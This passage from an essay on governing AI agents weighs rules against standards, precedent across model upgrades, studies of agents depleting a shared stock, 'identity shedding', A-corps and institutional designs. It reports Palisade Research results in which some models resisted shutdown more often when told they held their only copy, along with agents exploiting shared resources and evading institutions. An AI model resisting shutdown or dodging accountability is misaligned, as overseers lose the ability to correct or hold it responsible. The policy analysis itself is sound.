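The sentence could also lead agents to ignore a good rule. In all 40 projects, the file was out of date and the code was right. But when a team writes a rule to correct a bad practice, the existing code is often full of that practice, and agents following the sentence would copy it. Asking agents only to report disagreements avoids this risk. With the sentence, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, whereas Codex had mentioned them in only 2 of 80 runs without it. Maintainers could at least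 use such reports to see which rules to reconsider.

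## When the agents change faster than their rules

Instruction files go out of date when a project changes. Rules for agents can also go out of date when an operator replaces the model behind every agent on a shared machine, because the old rules then apply to agents with different skills and habits.

When agents change quickly, it is hard to design rules in advance because the designer has to foresee disputes between agents that don't exist yet. In Chupilkin's markets, open bidding worked tolerably for three models and badly for the fourth, which nobody could have learned from reading the rule. Even a good rule may become obsolete before it has been useful enough to justify the work of writing it. But people who rely on precedent face much the same problem, since precedents also come from disputes between particular agents.

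### How many decisions a rule must cover

The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguished rules from standards by when somebody decides what they require. For a rule, this happens before people act ("no job may hold the GPU for more than two hours"), and for a standard it happens afterwards, when somebody judges what they did ("no job may hold the GPU for an unreasonable time"). Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to use, because people have to guess what they require and a judge has to work out the answer. People are also more likely to follow a rule, since they can easily find out in advance what it requires. A rule is therefore worth writing if the same situation comes up often enough.

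Suppose a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and saves 1 unit on each decision it covers. It is worth writing only if it covers more than 100 decisions before it becomes obsolete. In the table, a change of model makes the agents' rules obsolete.

| Who shares the machine | Decisions a week | Weeks the rule is useful | Total saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small office | 1 | 80 | 80 | −20 |
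| Agents with a new model every six weeks | 40 | 6 | 240 | 140 |
| Agents with a new model every two weeks | 40 | 2 | 80 | −20 |
| Agents with a new model every six weeks and ten kinds of dispute | 4 of each kind | 6 | 24 | −76 |

Agents shorten the life of a rule but multiply the decisions it covers, so a rule may or may not be worth having. That also depends on how soon somebody removes it. If the rule in the second row stays in force for five weeks after the model changes, and then does as much harm per decision as it once did good, the gain of 140 becomes a loss of 60. This is a realistic risk because maintainers seldom delete rules.

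A designer can make a rule last longer by basing it on the machine instead of the agents. If a GPU has too little memory for two jobs, a rule that only one may run at a time will still be needed however many new models replace the current agents. A rule that agents must run every test twice, because they tend to misread the results, may become unnecessary with the next model.

Language models also change Kaplow's comparison, because they can apply a standard in seconds. If this cut the saving from having a rule to 0.2 per decision, it would take more than 500 decisions to make up for the extra work of writing the rule. Standards are also easier to keep through upgrades, since nobody has to rewrite "an unreasonable time" when the agents get faster. However, a new model may apply the same words differently, which could change the law overnight without anybody having decided to.

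### Who fills the gaps

Even a rule worth making won't cover everything. Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete Law*, call a law complete if it specifies every harmful action so clearly that people can apply it literally once they know the facts. They argue that no general law can do this, because it has to cover many people and many situations over a long time. Some laws leave out harmful actions, and others use terms whose limits are unclear. Very detailed laws still omit facts that turn out to matter. Laws are especially incomplete where technology changes quickly, because their drafters had older problems in mind.

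A legislature can avoid this problem by making a separate law for each case. In the nineteenth century, American states often passed special bills to create individual companies. The bills multiplied, along with allegations of corruption, and in 1897 Delaware amended its constitution to forbid them. A law for one case may fit it well, but it gives nobody else guidance and needs renegotiating whenever circumstances change. An operator who negotiated separate terms for every new agent would have the same problems.

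For Pistor and Xu, the important choice is therefore who may interpret the law, adapt it and extend it to new cases. Legislatures do this before any harm occurs. Courts do it afterwards, and only if somebody brings a case. Regulators can write rules in advance and start investigations themselves. Pistor and Xu conclude that where law is very incomplete, regulators do better than courts if the harmful actions can be standardised and would do a lot of damage to others, and that courts do better otherwise. They found that financial regulators with these powers emerged in England, Germany and the United States after courts had failed to enforce very incomplete laws effectively.

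The same test would sort disputes between agents. Flooding a job queue with millions of requests is easy to define and harms everyone who uses the queue, so a program should detect and stop it. Whether an agent was right to kill a job that had produced nothing for an hour depends on facts that nobody can list in advance, so somebody should judge it afterwards.

The test assumes that the regulator wants what is best for everyone. Pistor and Xu deliberately leave out corruption and capture (when a regulator comes to serve those it regulates), which they consider less fundamental. Both problems may matter more for agents, because the organisation that runs a shared machine often runs its own agents on it, as the dishonest host did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town.

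### Precedents that expire

A precedent has to meet a requirement much like Kaplow's. Reaching and recording a decision takes effort, and the decision helps later agents only if enough similar disputes follow before the agents change.

In an earlier example, losers challenged a bad rule in 40% of periods and a good rule in 10%, and judges decided at random. The good rule was then in force 80% of the time. Now suppose every upgrade reverses which rule is good.

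| Periods between upgrades | Time under the rule that suits the current agents |
|---|---|
| 4 | 49% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 40 | 74% |
| No upgrades | 80% |

When agents are upgraded every four periods, litigation does no better than picking one rule and never changing it, which would be right half the time. A designer who rewrote the rule at every upgrade, and chose correctly 70% of the time, would do better than precedent when upgrades come every ten periods, but worse when they come every forty.

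The example exaggerates the problem, because few upgrades would reverse everything. Its periods also represent opportunities to challenge a rule, not months, so agents that have forty disputes between upgrades can still learn from them. A court for agents could record which model was involved in each case, so that whoever decided later cases knew which precedents to treat with caution.

Precedent is a much worse way to learn about harm that nobody can undo. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write. If a dispute over a place in the queue costs the loser 50, it may be sensible to wait for the first dispute and learn from it, because the rule might never be needed. But if agents have a 5% chance of destroying data worth 10,000, the expected loss is 500, and a rule that prevents it is worth writing before the first case. Copies of one model often make the same choice, so many could destroy their data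 before anyone ruled on the first incident. In Google DeepMind's experiment, false proofs spread before anyone had read the complaints about them.

The threat of a later ruling may not prevent such harm either. Courts must wait for somebody to bring a case, and Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Law enforcement under incomplete law*, argue that this can leave wrongdoers undeterred. For serious and irreversible harm, it is safer to have software block the action, even if it applies a crude rule. The simulations of enforced rules give this some support, though agents in them sometimes switched to a different kind of harm.

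### Newer models and a shared stock

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which one bad round can destroy a shared stock, such as a fishery. In each of 20 rounds, agents choose between a modest share and one twice as large. If they all take the modest share every time, the stock recovers fully after each round and each agent earns 40 in total. If they all take the larger share in the first round, each earns 4 and the stock is destroyed, and no later agreement can restore it.

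Each model wrote hundreds of strategies in advance instead of choosing round by round. It was told to make some "collective" and others "exploitative", and it then turned them into programs. Willis and colleagues put these programs into groups of 4 to 256 agents.

When many agents had exploitative instructions, newer models tended to produce worse results for the group. In the fishery game, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini scored close to the worst possible result unless most agents had collective instructions. Without that majority, two older models, Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b, did better. In another game, agents could pay into a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally. Exploitative Claude agents got the lowest possible result, while exploitative agents running the older DeepSeek R1 still did well. But when every agent had collective instructions, only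 Claude achieved the best possible result in the fishery game at every group size.

The older models may look better partly because they were bad at following instructions. Mistral's exploitative strategies hardly differed from its collective ones, and a model that fails to follow an instruction to exploit others will seem cooperative. If so, an upgrade gives users more control over their agents, and the group's outcome depends more on what users ask for. The models also differed in size, maker and training, so their age may not explain the gap. The models tested are no longer the newest, and in Anthropic's experiments with conflicting orders, a newer model made peace more often. In both studies, agents under the same rules behaved differently when the model changed.

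Willis and colleagues also simulated people switching to whichever model and instruction had earned the most. They started with 512 users spread evenly over the choices and repeated the process for up to 200 generations. When agents played in groups of 64, an exploitative choice was the most common at the end of all 100 runs of each game. The final groups achieved between 5% and 20% of the possible gain from cooperating. In groups of four, collective instructions came out ahead in every run of the fishery game, but not in the other two games.

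These agents couldn't talk to one another or make rules, so the simulation shows only what competition may do without institutions. It still gives reason to doubt that good customs will build up by themselves. A custom of restraint may work well among one set of agents and then disappear because their users switch to agents that earn more.

### Who answers for a copied agent

A custom also needs somebody to hold responsible when an agent breaks it. In *SCARCE*, one agent argued that its rival had benefited from the tie-break rule in round 19 and should accept it now. If the operator had replaced the rival after round 20, it is unclear whether the new agent would have had any such obligation. A program that blocks a second claim to the same file doesn't have this problem, because it works the same way whichever agent makes the claim. Accumulated institutions that rely on promises and reputations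 are therefore more vulnerable to turnover than a designed block.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides the identity problem in two. "Thin" identity connects what an AI does to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. The paper argues that thin identity isn't enough, because even a careful owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does.

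A thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates thick identity. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins share their goals and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna may confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

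It is hard to tell whether copies of an AI are one agent or several. An agent can split into seventeen copies for a short task and then disappear. It can also work so closely with agents from other companies that nobody can say where one ends and another begins. Its operator can replace the model, instructions and memory one by one, and there may be no clear point at which it becomes a different agent. If two copies remember the same promise, the promise may bind both of them or neither. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down more often when told that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that a penalty on one copy may matter less to an agent that has others.

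An operator can also exploit the confusion. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, warn of "identity shedding", in which an agent keeps its skills and money but drops its reputation, debts and penalties. People do this with shell companies, and agents could do it much faster. Chaffer and colleagues want each agent to have a permanent identity that nobody can transfer. They compare this with maritime law, which long ago made ships liable in their own right because the owners were often far away or unknown.

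A permanent identity still doesn't stop an operator from copying the agent's software and registering the copy as a newcomer. The market would have to give newcomers little trust or require a deposit from them. Either measure burdens honest newcomers, and most agents are new in a population that changes quickly.

An upgrade also reduces what other agents can learn from a permanent record. Suppose an agent broke its promises last month and now runs on a different model. Holding the operator to the old debts makes sense, since the operator chose both models. But the old record may be a poor guide to whether the agent will keep its promises. A useful register would therefore have to keep the operator's debts separate from each model's record.

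Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which would have publicly registered human owners but be run by AIs. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Each of its official acts would carry a secure digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give other AIs limited permission to use it. The law would fix this outer form and leave the AIs to work out the internal arrangements. The corporation would remain liable for its debts even if its owner replaced every AI inside it.

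The proposal doesn't require anyone to find out which AIs share a goal. An AI that controlled an A-corp would need the A-corp's money and computing power, so it would have a reason to share control only with AIs it trusted to pursue the same ends. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect that the surviving A-corps would eventually behave like single agents with coherent goals, and that fines would deter them.

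Fines can only deter an A-corp that has something to lose. If an A-corp can gain 80 by breaking a contract and expects to be caught half the time, the fine would have to be at least 160 to deter it. But if the A-corp owns only 50, its expected loss is 25, so it still gains by cheating. A minimum deposit might fix this, but it would make A-corps more expensive to set up for honest purposes. Competition between A-corps favours lawful conduct only if breaking the law is unprofitable, and in Willis and colleagues' larger groups, exploitation earned very high payoffs.

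### A fixed frame in which rules can grow

The A-corp leaves open what rules these entities should follow towards one another. Several writers propose fixing a framework in advance and letting the rules inside it change as cases arise. Their proposals differ in what they fix and in who makes the final decisions.

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast modelled how a public classification of wrongs can coordinate a boycott, and Hadfield has extended the idea to AI. She wants developers to build agents with "normative competence". Such an agent can notice when others impose a penalty, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust. It should also help to enforce the rules on others. Agents also need institutions that classify conduct as acceptable or not, in a form that AI can read and fast enough for AI to use.

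In this proposal, the agents' ability to learn rules is fixed in advance, and so are the qualities that make an institution's decisions worth following, such as clarity, stability and neutrality. The rules themselves can grow and change. The institution decides what counts as a wrong, and in a democracy the people control the institution. This suits a changing population because a new agent only has to know where to look up the rules, rather than having the right ones trained in. Similarly, when a legislature makes seat belts compulsory, most drivers soon start wearing them.

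The strongest objection is that an agent about to be replaced has little reason to help enforce a rule. In the earlier boycott example, joining cost a buyer 20 and then saved 10 in each of four further periods. An agent that expects to be replaced after one more period would save only 10, so it would do better to ignore the wrong. Operators might count the later savings and order their agents to join, but the institution would then depend more on the operators' loyalty than on the agents' competence. *NormGym* also found that current agents have trouble learning unstated rules from penalties.

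Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, specifies much more in advance. The plan follows the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each task into four parts and assigns an institution to each part, for sixteen in all. They range from bodies that fund agents' work to one that monitors agents' values for drift.

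Core human values and a written constitution, with a procedure for amending it, would limit everything else. Precedents could accumulate in a registry kept by an appeals body. Agents could also develop informal norms, but a formal process would review them and refer difficult ones to people. A separate institution would teach the rules to new agents and record which earlier agents each one came from. Human-supervised panels could settle disputes, and people would keep ultimate authority over values.

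Ruan compared this plan with OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents that can find one another and interact across the internet. Ruan divided the sixteen institutions into 64 functions and found public evidence for at most 19% of them. Most of what existed was technical infrastructure. Ruan thinks the rest should be built now, before the agents' habits become hard to change. Wikipedia's experience suggests that early rules last, which is also a reason to worry about getting them wrong.

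Ruan accepts the most serious objection, that agents under competitive pressure may treat the institutions as obstacles to get round. Parsons's theory can help designers decide what to build, but it can't show whether agents will comply. Ruan would therefore combine it with penalties and technical controls designed to withstand hostile agents. There is also no evidence yet that a society of agents needs all sixteen institutions. Ruan calls the full set a recommendation, and grants that it would look weaker if a society of agents stayed cooperative and under human control with fewer than eight. Building all sixteen before finding out whether fewer are enough would be expensive.

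Applying the law of agency to AI agents would require far fewer new institutions, because the courts already exist. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, what it must report, or whether it may delegate some of the work to other agents. Courts have long used principles of authority, loyalty and delegation to handle similar questions about human agents.

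These principles and the courts' power to apply them are fixed, but human judges can develop case law on what the principles require of AI. The principles are standards in Kaplow's sense, and they concern what the user authorised more than how a particular model behaves. For example, a ruling that an agent may not secretly trade away its user's place in a queue would still make sense after the next upgrade.

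Kolt doubts whether the usual ways of controlling an agent will work on AI. Rewards, supervision and penalties are harder to use when nobody can interpret an agent's decisions and it acts at enormous speed and scale. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and establish who is liable for them.

Courts are also slow. Even if a court decided a dispute between agents within two years, the agents' operators might have changed models several times by then. Operators could still learn from the ruling what they must forbid their agents to do.
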